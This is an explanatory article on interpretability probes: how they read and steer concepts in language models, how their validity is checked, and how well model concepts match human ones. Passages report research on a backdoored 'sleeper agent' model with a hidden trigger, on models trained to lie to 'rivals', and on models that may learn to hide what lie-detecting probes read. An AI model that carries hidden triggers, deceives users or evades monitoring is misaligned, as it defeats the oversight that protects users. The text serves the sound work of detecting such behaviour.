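# Reading and Changing a Language Model's Concepts with Probes, and What This Shows About Its Reasoning

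## What is a language model's internal ontology, and what would it mean to read it?

A language model's internal ontology is the set of distinctions the model draws and computes with, whether or not people have names for them. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers choose how to train it but don't specify everything it should tell apart, such as countries, lies or musical keys, so it must form its distinctions during training. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute, try to read the ontology by describing these distinctions in human terms. They sometimes also alter one to see how the output changes.

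### One sentence on its way through a model

Given the unfinished sentence "The capital of the country of the Eiffel Tower is", a model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a fixed list of numbers for each one. From then on, the text exists inside the model only as lists of numbers, one list per token, each often several thousand numbers long. The list for one token at one stage of processing is called an activation. A list of *d* numbers also gives the coordinates of a point in *d*-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations as points or arrows in "activation space".

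The lists then pass through layers, usually dozens of them in a row. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer does two things. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones: at "Tower" it can bring in "Eiffel", so that the activation there comes to stand for a particular landmark. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activation separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, connect MLPs with the retrieval of facts, which here might include the country the landmark stands in. Neither step overwrites the activation. Each adds to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling,

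activation after a layer = activation before it + attention's output + MLP's output.

This running total is the residual stream. The Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the stream at "is" holds little more than the identity of that word. At the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the model answers correctly, "Paris" gets the highest score.

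Something between the prompt and the answer has to connect the Eiffel Tower to Paris. The model might first compute that the tower is in France, then that the capital of France is Paris. It might also go straight from "Eiffel Tower" to "Paris", because the two often appear close together in text, without computing anything about France. Both routes produce the same token, so we can't tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

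### What "ontology" means here

The word "ontology" comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Ontology* describes it, to a first approximation, as the study of what there is, including whether numbers or properties exist. A model's internal ontology doesn't settle such questions, since a model can tell unicorns from horses even though unicorns don't exist. The branch of philosophical ontology that studies ontological commitment is closer, because it asks what things a person's beliefs commit them to. But it starts from statements the person accepts, so it doesn't apply directly to a model's activations, which aren't statements.

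In computing, an ontology is a scheme of categories and relations that people write down, often to organise a database. A common example is WordNet, which sorts English words by meaning. *From Found to Designed* (2026) separates conceptual structure that forms inside a model from structure that comes from such human-made resources. Only the first kind belongs to the model's internal ontology. Researchers often check it against a human-made ontology, but *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this comparison can underrate a model, because some of its concepts may have no counterpart in the human scheme.

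AI safety researchers disagree about how large that mismatch gets. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) expects most human concepts to translate into the internal ontology of a powerful AI. He gives about a 10 to 20% chance to the view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, that human concepts will fail to translate where it matters.

The entries in an internal ontology are concepts, which Barez and colleagues define as distinct, reusable units of information that one can identify across different contexts. They deliberately do not require that a person be able to describe a concept. An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues, recounted in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), shows why. They studied a network trained only on lists of moves in the game Othello, and tried to recover the position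 on the board from its activations. A simple linear classifier was 62 to 75% accurate at identifying stones as black or white, but 99% accurate at identifying which belonged to the player about to move. The network represented the stones as "mine" and "yours" rather than as black and white. Converting these to colours also requires knowing whose turn it is, and a linear classifier cannot combine the two facts.

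### Concepts as directions

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the arrow from "man" to "woman" in a language network's activation space was roughly the same as the arrow from "king" to "queen", so adding it to "king" gave a point near "queen". The network seemed to represent gender as a direction.

The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. In its usual form it holds that a network represents concepts as directions in activation space, so that an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum,

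*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α is how strongly that concept is present. At "Tower" the sum might contain a large amount of *landmark*, a fair amount of *France* and a little of *singular noun*. To measure how much France there is, one projects *h* onto the France direction: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. To put more France in, one adds a multiple of the direction. If the hypothesis holds, reading and changing a concept are both a matter of simple arithmetic, which explains a good deal of its appeal. Lee and colleagues counted 447 papers that used the phrase in 2025, against 11 in 2023.

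They are also unsure that it should be called a hypothesis. The strong version, that all concepts are directions, is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is true, but almost no result could contradict it. A more useful claim has to specify the model, the layer, the concept and the test data, because the results depend on all of them. One early set of word vectors solved 75% of analogy puzzles on one test and under 30% on a larger one. Jack Merullo and colleagues found a consistent direction for the relation between countries and capitals in two models, GPT-J and OLMo, but none for the relation between companies and their chief executives, whose names appear together less often. The Eiffel Tower sentence is therefore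 a favourable case for finding a direction.

We describe concepts as directions rather than as single neurons because many neurons respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Each neuron outputs one number, so if one neuron tracked only France and another only wine, we could read each concept from its own neuron. The best-known explanation for why neurons respond to several concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts in its activations than the activations have dimensions.

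A toy case shows how the packing could work. Give a model two neurons, which makes its activation space a flat plane, and three concepts whose directions stand 120 degrees apart. The first neuron can lie along one concept's direction, but its value will still shift when either of the other two is present. Reading by projection works anyway, up to a point:

- With one concept present, the projection gives 1 for that concept and −½ for the two absent ones, so a reader can easily pick the right one.
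- With two present, each reads only ½.
- With all three present the arrows cancel, the activation is zero, and everything is lost.

So the scheme is useful as long as few concepts are present at once. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold an enormous number of directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and any two of them interfere far less than they would in two dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can come to represent several concepts for other reasons.

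### Why such simple reading might work

It is a little surprising that linear methods work on transformers, which are deep and highly nonlinear. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, look for the reason in the architecture. The MLP is nonlinear, and so is the step in which attention selects tokens. But attention then copies the selected tokens' content by multiplying their activations by a fixed matrix, and the final unembedding is also a fixed matrix. Both of these steps therefore read information from the residual stream linearly.

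Suppose a later part of the model picks up *France* by projecting the activation onto a fixed list of weights, *w*. For the word "France" and the phrase "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to have the same effect on that part, their activations must have the same projection onto *w*, so they can differ only at right angles to it. For a yes-or-no concept, then, only the activation's component along one direction matters, whatever the wording. A probe that finds this direction repeats a calculation the model already performs.

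The argument is neat, but it covers less than the paper's title suggests. The proof assumes that a linear exit can recover the concepts, so the argument applies only to concepts for which this is true. It doesn't establish which concepts those are.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap round after 96. They replaced the model's linear final step with a small nonlinear network. The model got about 95% of new problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. In some runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and then the probe succeeded too. So a network with a nonlinear final step can hold information in a form that linear tools mostly miss.

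They also tested whether a word's activations give the direction for the concept it names. Using only the activations for five country names, they matched descriptions like "the country of the Eiffel Tower" to the right country 83% of the time in LLaMA3-8B. With six emotions, they got 52% right. Both figures come from the single best attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention step), which makes them higher than they would be for a typical head. They are still far above guessing, but the activations for an emotion word don't give a complete account of what the model represents about that emotion.

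### Having, decoding, using and changing a concept

A concept probe is a classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict from a model's activations whether a concept is present. If the probe does well on texts it was not trained on, the concept is decodable.

Steering means adding a concept's direction to the activations while the model runs. For instance, adding the *France* direction while the model processes a sentence about the Colosseum might change the capital it predicts from Rome to Paris.

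It is easy to slide from a result with either technique to a claim about what the model "knows" or "thinks". At least four separate questions hide in such claims:

1. Does the model have the concept? That is, does it draw the distinction between France and everything else in a stable way, across different wordings?
2. Can an outsider decode it from the activations?
3. Does the model use it in producing this particular answer?
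4. Can an outsider change it, and get the change in behaviour that one would expect?

A model can have a concept that a given probe fails to decode. The modular arithmetic network had the information it needed to answer, but the linear probe mostly failed to decode it. A probe can also decode a concept that the model doesn't have. For example, it might detect the word "Eiffel" in the activations and learn from its own training examples that Eiffel goes with France. The knowledge of geography would then be in the probe.

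Decoding a concept also doesn't show that the model uses it, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A probe could decode *France* perfectly at "Tower" even if the model reached "Paris" by the shortcut. The country would then be present in the activations but irrelevant to the answer.

A good reading direction also need not be a good steering direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a classifier may separate a concept's classes even when no consistent direction exists for manipulating the concept. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the two directions are different kinds of mathematical object. For example, suppose we record one coordinate of the activations in units ten times smaller, so that every value on it becomes ten times larger. The steering direction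 that takes a sentence from Italy to France must then be ten times larger on that coordinate, while the probe's weight on it must be ten times smaller to keep the reading the same. Both directions are lists of *d* numbers, and a programmer can add either one to an activation, but they need not point the same way.

Researchers also have to estimate directions from a limited set of example texts, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that the result can pick up whatever else those texts had in common. For example, a direction for France estimated from travel writing may also partly represent wine. According to Barez and colleagues, even a correct account of what the model uses may not let researchers control the model, partly because other components can make up for the one they altered.

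### What transparent reasoning would require

A model's reasoning would be transparent if an outsider could know all the important concepts that produced its answer, and in what order. A concept can reasonably be counted as important if removing it would have changed that answer, or the answers to closely related questions.

Identifying *which concepts* a model used takes more than listing those that can be decoded from its activations, because it may not have used all of them. The model's answer isn't enough either, since different concepts can lead to the same answer. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered 6 to two counting problems, but a method for putting activations into words returned *combinations* for one and *permutations* for the other. These are different ways of counting, and a model that confused them would make mistakes on other problems.

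Within a single token, concepts can follow one another from layer to layer, as *landmark*, *France* and *Paris* would on the longer route. Across tokens, a model can also build on what it has already written. Anthropic has tracked the order of concepts across layers with its Jacobian lens, a method that lists the words an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when the company's researchers asked its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed *halfway* and *done* along the way, though neither word was in the prompt or the output.

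Completeness is by far the hardest of these demands to meet. The same lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and it misses most of the model's features. More generally, Barez and colleagues observe that an analysis may correctly identify an MLP that retrieves a fact about Paris and still miss other pathways that contribute to the same answer. In the Eiffel Tower sentence, a good experiment could show that *France* mattered, but it would not rule out that the shortcut was also running, or some third process that nobody has named and so nobody has trained a probe to detect.

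## How is a concept probe built, and what does its accuracy show?

The first step in building a concept probe is to decide what counts as an example of the concept and collect text that fits. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built probes for four concepts, including ambition. They wrote a definition of ambition and took short passages from old books as templates. For each template, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write one new passage that showed ambition and one that didn't. From a remark by a Miss Anstice about some girls, it produced "I aim to reach a million followers this year" and "I need the followers to see this". Because the two passages have a similar structure, a probe can't easily tell them apart by something irrelevant such as sentence length.

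GPT-4o also labelled the passages. The researchers refined its prompt until its labels matched human ones more than 90% of the time. They kept only pairs with opposite labels, which left 11,854 passages.

Next they ran each passage through the model they wanted to study and saved an activation. In Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta, this is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

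score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

Here *h* is the activation, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns large positive totals into scores near 1 and large negative totals into scores near 0. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until passages with ambition score high and the others score low. The researchers kept 20% of the passages out of training and tested the probe on those. The probe at layer 15 of 32 classified 91% of them correctly.

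Accuracy depends on how common the concept is and on where researchers put the cutoff between "yes" and "no". If only 1% of passages showed ambition, a probe that always output "no" would be 99% accurate. Many researchers therefore report the AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it. Because the AUROC doesn't use a cutoff, it doesn't show whether a cutoff chosen on one set of texts will work on another.

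### What a probe measures

Some early work on linear probes was about images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a network without affecting it. They tested probes on ResNet-50, a network that names the object in a photo. A probe on the raw pixels named the wrong object 99% of the time, while one near the end of the network was wrong 31% of the time.

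The layers put information about the object into a form that a linear classifier could read. They can't have added any, because each layer works only from what earlier layers pass on, so everything the network has about a particular photo was already in the pixels. A probe's accuracy therefore measures how accessible some information is, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

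High probe accuracy doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through layers of random weights. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend comparing any probe with one trained on random representations.

The ResNet-50 probes predicted the same labels as the network. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) let users probe for any concept they could illustrate with pictures, sometimes as few as 30, such as "striped". They trained a linear classifier to separate these pictures from random ones, and called the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector.

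They also warned that an arbitrary set of pictures will produce such a vector. So they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discarded a concept unless its apparent effect on the network's output was consistent. A vector that passes this test can still contain more than its label suggests. When they sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the "CEO" vector, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because chief executives often wear pinstriped suits.

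### Choosing a layer, a token and a classifier

There is no rule for choosing the layer, so researchers usually train a probe at every layer. Abdelwahab and colleagues mostly used the activation at a passage's last token, since attention can bring information there from all the earlier tokens. Before the first layer, the activation represents only the last token, and the ambition probe was about as accurate as guessing. It was 81% accurate after one layer and 92% accurate after the last.

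The researchers also tried averaging the activations of all the tokens, which worked better at most layers. But the probe was already 87% accurate with this average before the first layer, when the model had only looked up each token in a table. Much of what the probe detects in these short passages is probably vocabulary, such as "aim" and "reach", which one could find without a language model.

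In *The Geometry of Truth*, a study of whether models represent truth, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran an experiment to choose which token's activations to probe. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. Then they replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from a run in which the city was Toronto. Replacing an activation at the end of the statement made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", so the model seemed to store information about the whole statement there. They chose the full stop because, at the word before it, the activations sometimes grouped by the word itself, with all the statements ending in "China" close together.

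Different ways of fitting a linear probe can also give different directions. Suppose that each activation has only two numbers, that the truth of a statement moves activations along (1, 0), and that its topic moves them along (0.6, 0.8).

- The *mean difference* is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. If topics are equally common in both groups, their effect cancels and the result points along (1, 0). But a reading along (1, 0) also picks up 0.6 of any change in topic.
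- *Logistic regression*, the standard way to fit the formula above, tends towards (1, −0.75) if topics vary a lot. This ignores topic completely, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

Logistic regression thus separates true statements from false ones more cleanly here, but the mean difference gives the direction in which the activations shift when a statement is true rather than false. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2, mean-difference probes generalised about as well as the others, and their directions had more influence on the model's answers.

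A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can fit any labels on 4,097 passages, unless the passages' activations all lie in fewer than 4,096 dimensions, so its accuracy on its training passages means little. Abdelwahab and colleagues compressed the activations before training so that the probe needed fewer weights. At layer 15, a probe with 40 weights was 78% accurate and one with 80 was 80% accurate, compared with 91% for the full probe. A few dozen dimensions therefore carry most of the signal about ambition.

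### Did the probe find the concept or learn the task?

A probe can learn a fact that the model doesn't encode, like the probe that learned to match Eiffel with France. Abdelwahab and colleagues checked for this by training probes on randomly shuffled labels and testing them on the real ones. Accuracy fell to about 50%. But this result was almost inevitable, because a probe trained on random labels can't predict the real ones, however well it memorises.

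Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a more demanding check. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that assigned each word in a sentence to one of 45 grammatical categories, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorising each word's category. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

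| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do almost equally well on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on random labels, so it could have got most of its score by memorising each word's usual category. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which makes memorising easier.

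This last result also points to a weakness in the method. The control task is supposed to measure what the probe can do by itself, yet the same kind of probe scored 71.2% on it at one layer and 65.2% at the other. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that if only the probe were responsible for success on the control task, it should succeed whatever activations it gets. Although the labels are random, the probe can still use the model's activations to identify the words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes penalizing a probe's complexity directly, so that a concept counts as better encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

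Selectivity has nevertheless become common. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use it to define decodability for 12 concepts at 19 points in the training of two small models. Selectivity is most useful when the control matches the shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines which activations from a model's written reasoning let the model recover the answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. A control that shuffled the labels within each position kept this shortcut available, but the real probes still beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

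On artificial tasks, the gap between a probe's accuracy and its control's can be nearly as large as possible. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for parity (whether a running count is odd or even) were at least 99.97% accurate, while control probes stayed at 50%. Natural concepts like ambition have no exact definition, and few probes for them come close to these results.

### How much of an activation is about the concept?

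Even a selective probe doesn't show how large a part the concept plays in the activation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained probes on wav2vec2, a speech model. At its best layer, a probe for who was speaking was 94.5% accurate, and a probe for which speech sound the speaker was making was 70.3% accurate. The higher score doesn't show that the speaker's identity plays a larger part in the activation than the speech sound, because the two tasks differ in difficulty and in their number of possible answers.

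Their *encoding probe* runs in the opposite direction. It takes a list of named properties, such as the speaker, the speech sound and the pitch, and predicts the activation from them. One measures the result by the share of variation in the activations that it fails to explain:

unexplained variance = squared prediction error ÷ total squared variation.

To measure how much a property contributes, researchers retrain the encoding probe without it and see how much the unexplained variance grows. By this measure, speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity to wav2vec2's activations, although speakers were easier to decode. The contrast between decoding and contribution was sharper in a version trained further to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from its top layers, but leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe barely increased the unexplained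 variance, whereas leaving out speaker identity made almost all of the variance unexplained.

The encoding probe also helps address Hewitt and Liang's concern that a grammar probe may only detect which word is present. In BERT, an early Google language model, leaving out grammatical properties made the predictions worse even when the encoding probe still had information about the words. Grammar therefore seems to contribute something beyond the words themselves. However, Shen and colleagues represented the words with a standard set of word vectors, so some of grammar's apparent contribution may be information about the words that these vectors lack. They also caution that a property's measured contribution depends on how many numbers are used to describe it. A concept that takes up little of an activation could still determine the model's answer.

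### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth is perhaps the concept researchers would most like to probe for, since a working truth probe could reveal when a model outputs a statement it represents as false. Truth also shows how a probe can pass its tests and still detect the wrong thing.

Marks and Tegmark wrote simple statements that are either true or false, such as that a city is in some country or that one number is larger than another. The activations for true and false statements separated clearly along a line. But another property, such as how probable the text is, could produce the same separation. True statements about where cities are tend to be probable text, and the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the statement was 0.85. For statements that a city is *not* in some country, the correlation was −0.63. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example,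 the model gives France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false.

Adding "not" to a statement about places changes whether it is true, but not which places it links. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false plain statements was opposite to the one for negated statements in early layers, roughly at right angles to it in middle layers, and aligned with it only later. "Larger than" and "smaller than" also gave opposite directions in this model, but the same direction in the much bigger LLaMA-2-70B. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models and earlier layers may represent something like "these two things are closely associated", and that a more general notion of truth appears with scale.

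A probe trained only on plain statements may be detecting either truth or association, since both fit its labels. Only truth fits the labels once the training set also includes negated statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) recounts a 2024 finding by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that a direction learned from plain statements mixes general truth with a component that depends on whether the statement is negated. Training on both plain and negated statements separates the two.

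Success on quite different data doesn't guarantee that a probe has the right concept either. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as the year 2024. The researchers took the mean difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. This direction identified the prompts that set off the behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers' explanation was that the trigger moved the activations so far that many directions would have separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The probe can warn of the harmful behaviour in this model, but its score is weak evidence that the direction means "danger".

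### Labels that people can't supply

People can easily label negated statements about cities, but they can't label questions whose answers they don't know, and a powerful model might contain knowledge that people lack.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, describes the resulting problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. Suppose we train a system to report from the AI's internal state whether the diamond is still there, and we label the training examples by looking at the camera picture. If the picture is right in every example, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" have the same labels, so the system could learn either. One would be true and the other false only if someone had tampered with the camera, and then the person labelling the example would get it wrong.

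Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They gave a model each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a probe to give the two versions scores *p*₊ and *p*₋ that minimise

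(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)².

The first term is small if the scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of opposite statements should. The second is small if at least one score is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and scores of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45. The formula doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", so the researchers evaluated the probe using whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

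CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test used prompts that began with wrongly answered questions, to encourage the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models. The exception was UnifiedQA, where the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So in at least one case, a probe stayed accurate when the model's own answers became less accurate.

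Many features besides truth satisfy the same formula. For example, a probe that scores "Yes" as 1 and "No" as 0 for every question about animals, and does the reverse for every other question, has a loss of exactly zero, although it detects only the topic. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) made this objection and found that CCS picks up prominent features that have nothing to do with knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes how this can happen. The most prominent difference between the two versions of a question is the word "Yes" or "No" itself. Burns and colleagues remove this difference by subtracting the average activation of each group, and CCS then tends to find the next most prominent one, which may not be truth.

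Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, tested CCS in 16 models on pairs of statements, one expressing a harmful stereotype and the other contradicting it. They checked whether the probe's scores were coherent, meaning that it rejected one statement in a pair when it accepted the other. In models where the scores were coherent, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" made them less so. This is some evidence that the probe responds to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word. But it doesn't show that the probe detects truth, because the harmful statements were also the offensive ones, and a probe for offensiveness could have produced the same scores.

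### When a model has learned to lie

Researchers have also tried to use truth probes as lie detectors, with mixed results. Jayabahu cites an experiment in which the probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on deception they hadn't been trained on. In another experiment, the average AUROC fell to 0.376 after the models were trained further. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and the models may have learned to hide the information the probes detect.

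Jayabahu shows that a simpler explanation is possible. In a small game, a model's prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the number. The model should tell allies the truth and give rivals the other number. Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival. A truth probe trained on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals.

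To be wrong this consistently, a probe needs information about the truth. In conversations with allies, the secret number and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the labels fit both equally well. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer must be one minus its AUROC for the truth, or 0.994. When Jayabahu trained probes on both kinds of conversation, the AUROC for the truth was 1.000 in each of three training runs, which shows that the secret number was still decodable. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

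Probes trained on conversations with allies don't always fail with rivals. They scored 0.815 and 0.969 on two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was. But testing a probe on new conversations with allies doesn't show whether it will work with rivals. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions to deceive rivals and tested two probes on the same conversations, one trained under the current instruction and one under an earlier instruction. For one of the instructions, both probes were perfect on new conversations with allies, but with rivals they scored 0.080 and 0.986.

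Including lies in the training data is a good remedy, but it requires labelled examples of the model lying, and nobody has these for a model that they haven't yet caught lying. The game is also unusually easy for a probe, because the prompt states the secret number and the probe may be reading a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the number by comparing two quantities. The probe did no better than chance up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 only later, whereas a number stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. This suggests that the probe was reading something the model had computed. Probes trained on two of the four question formats also worked on the other two, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98. However, probes trained on the easy version could fail badly on the hard one, scoring as low as 0.282. No model that Jayabahu tested lied reliably when it had to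 work out the number.

### From short passages to longer texts

A probe used for monitoring would have to follow a concept through a long text after training on short ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues tested this with 50 stories of 32 sentences each, in which ambition appeared only in the two sentences that linked the paragraphs. They applied the ambition probe after every word. In Llama-3-8B, the probe's average score rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell again afterwards.

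The version that averaged activations over all the words so far had done very well on short passages but missed the pattern here, because two sentences barely change an average over thirty sentences. So the probe on the latest word does more than add up vocabulary across the whole text, though it may still be responding to the vocabulary of the current sentence.

The curve is an average over 50 stories, smoothed over ten words, so it doesn't show how often the probe would raise a false alarm in a single story. GPT-4o wrote both the stories and the training passages, so the stories tested the probe on texts of a different length but not on texts by a different author. The ambition also belonged to characters in stories the model was reading. The researchers present such probes as a way to monitor what a model is "thinking" about, but a probe that detects ambition in a sentence about Jake's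 followers may not detect the model's own ambition.

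## How closely do a model's concepts match human categories?

Every probe so far has started from a human label such as "ambition" or "true". If the probe works, the activations for clear examples differ from those for clear non-examples. But the model's boundary for the concept may still differ from the human one, or its central examples may include cases that people find odd. The ambition probe was unlikely to reveal such differences, because keeping only pairs with opposite labels leaves out many borderline cases. Other researchers have therefore compared whole systems of concepts, looking at which things people and models group together and how they arrange the members of each group.

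### Two expectations

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth favours, holds that the world makes some concepts much more useful than others. Trees have so much in common that anything that has to make predictions about them, whether a person or a neural network, is better off with a concept of trees. Different minds should therefore arrive at many of the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth adds that human concepts must also translate into an AI's ontology reasonably briefly. If natural abstraction failed badly, he would expect interpretability to yield at best weak correlations that break down in new situations.

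Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale", expects some of an AI's concepts to match human ones better than others. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he says he wouldn't be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI, because it helps to predict the natural world. He expects a worse match for concepts about actions, and worse still for concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, people have the concept "easy to understand" because understanding takes them effort. An AI with nothing like effort might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them.

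Yudkowsky counts human values among the concepts that depend on the thinker. Another commenter objected that an AI has to model what goes on inside people to predict them, so it would need a concept of their values anyway.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, gives more general reasons to expect a mismatch. There may be many good ways to divide up the world, and the one we use may depend on human needs. The history of physics also suggests that there may be better concepts than ours for hard problems. The essay predicts little divergence over dogs and tables, since a more capable system may find no better way to identify them than ours. It predicts much more over physics, mathematics and concepts invented for a single purpose, like the pawn in chess.

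The natural abstraction hypothesis would be less plausible if separately trained models predicted the same things equally well but used very different concepts, or if the match with human concepts got steadily worse as models improved. The opposing view would be less plausible if the match stayed close in more capable systems, especially if it extended to values and other concepts that depend on the thinker. Evidence about everyday objects doesn't favor either view, because both sides expect a fairly good match there.

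### Do separately trained models agree with one another?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its argument resembles Wentworth's. Each additional task constrains a representation further, so fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger models are more likely to reach the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

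They also prove convergence for an idealised world in which every event produces exactly one image and exactly one caption. In such a world, two images occur close together in time exactly as often as their captions do. Networks that learn to tell which observations occur together can arrange them so that

similarity of *a* and *b* = log [P(*a* and *b* together) ÷ (P(*a*) × P(*b*))] + constant.

The probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so a network trained on images and one trained on captions learn the same similarities. But real images and captions don't correspond exactly. Huh and colleagues point out that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that it is hard to see how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

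The activations of two models can't be compared number by number, since they may not even have the same length. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, and counted how many of the ten were the same items:

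agreement = number of shared neighbours ÷ 10, averaged over all the items.

Better language models agreed more with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

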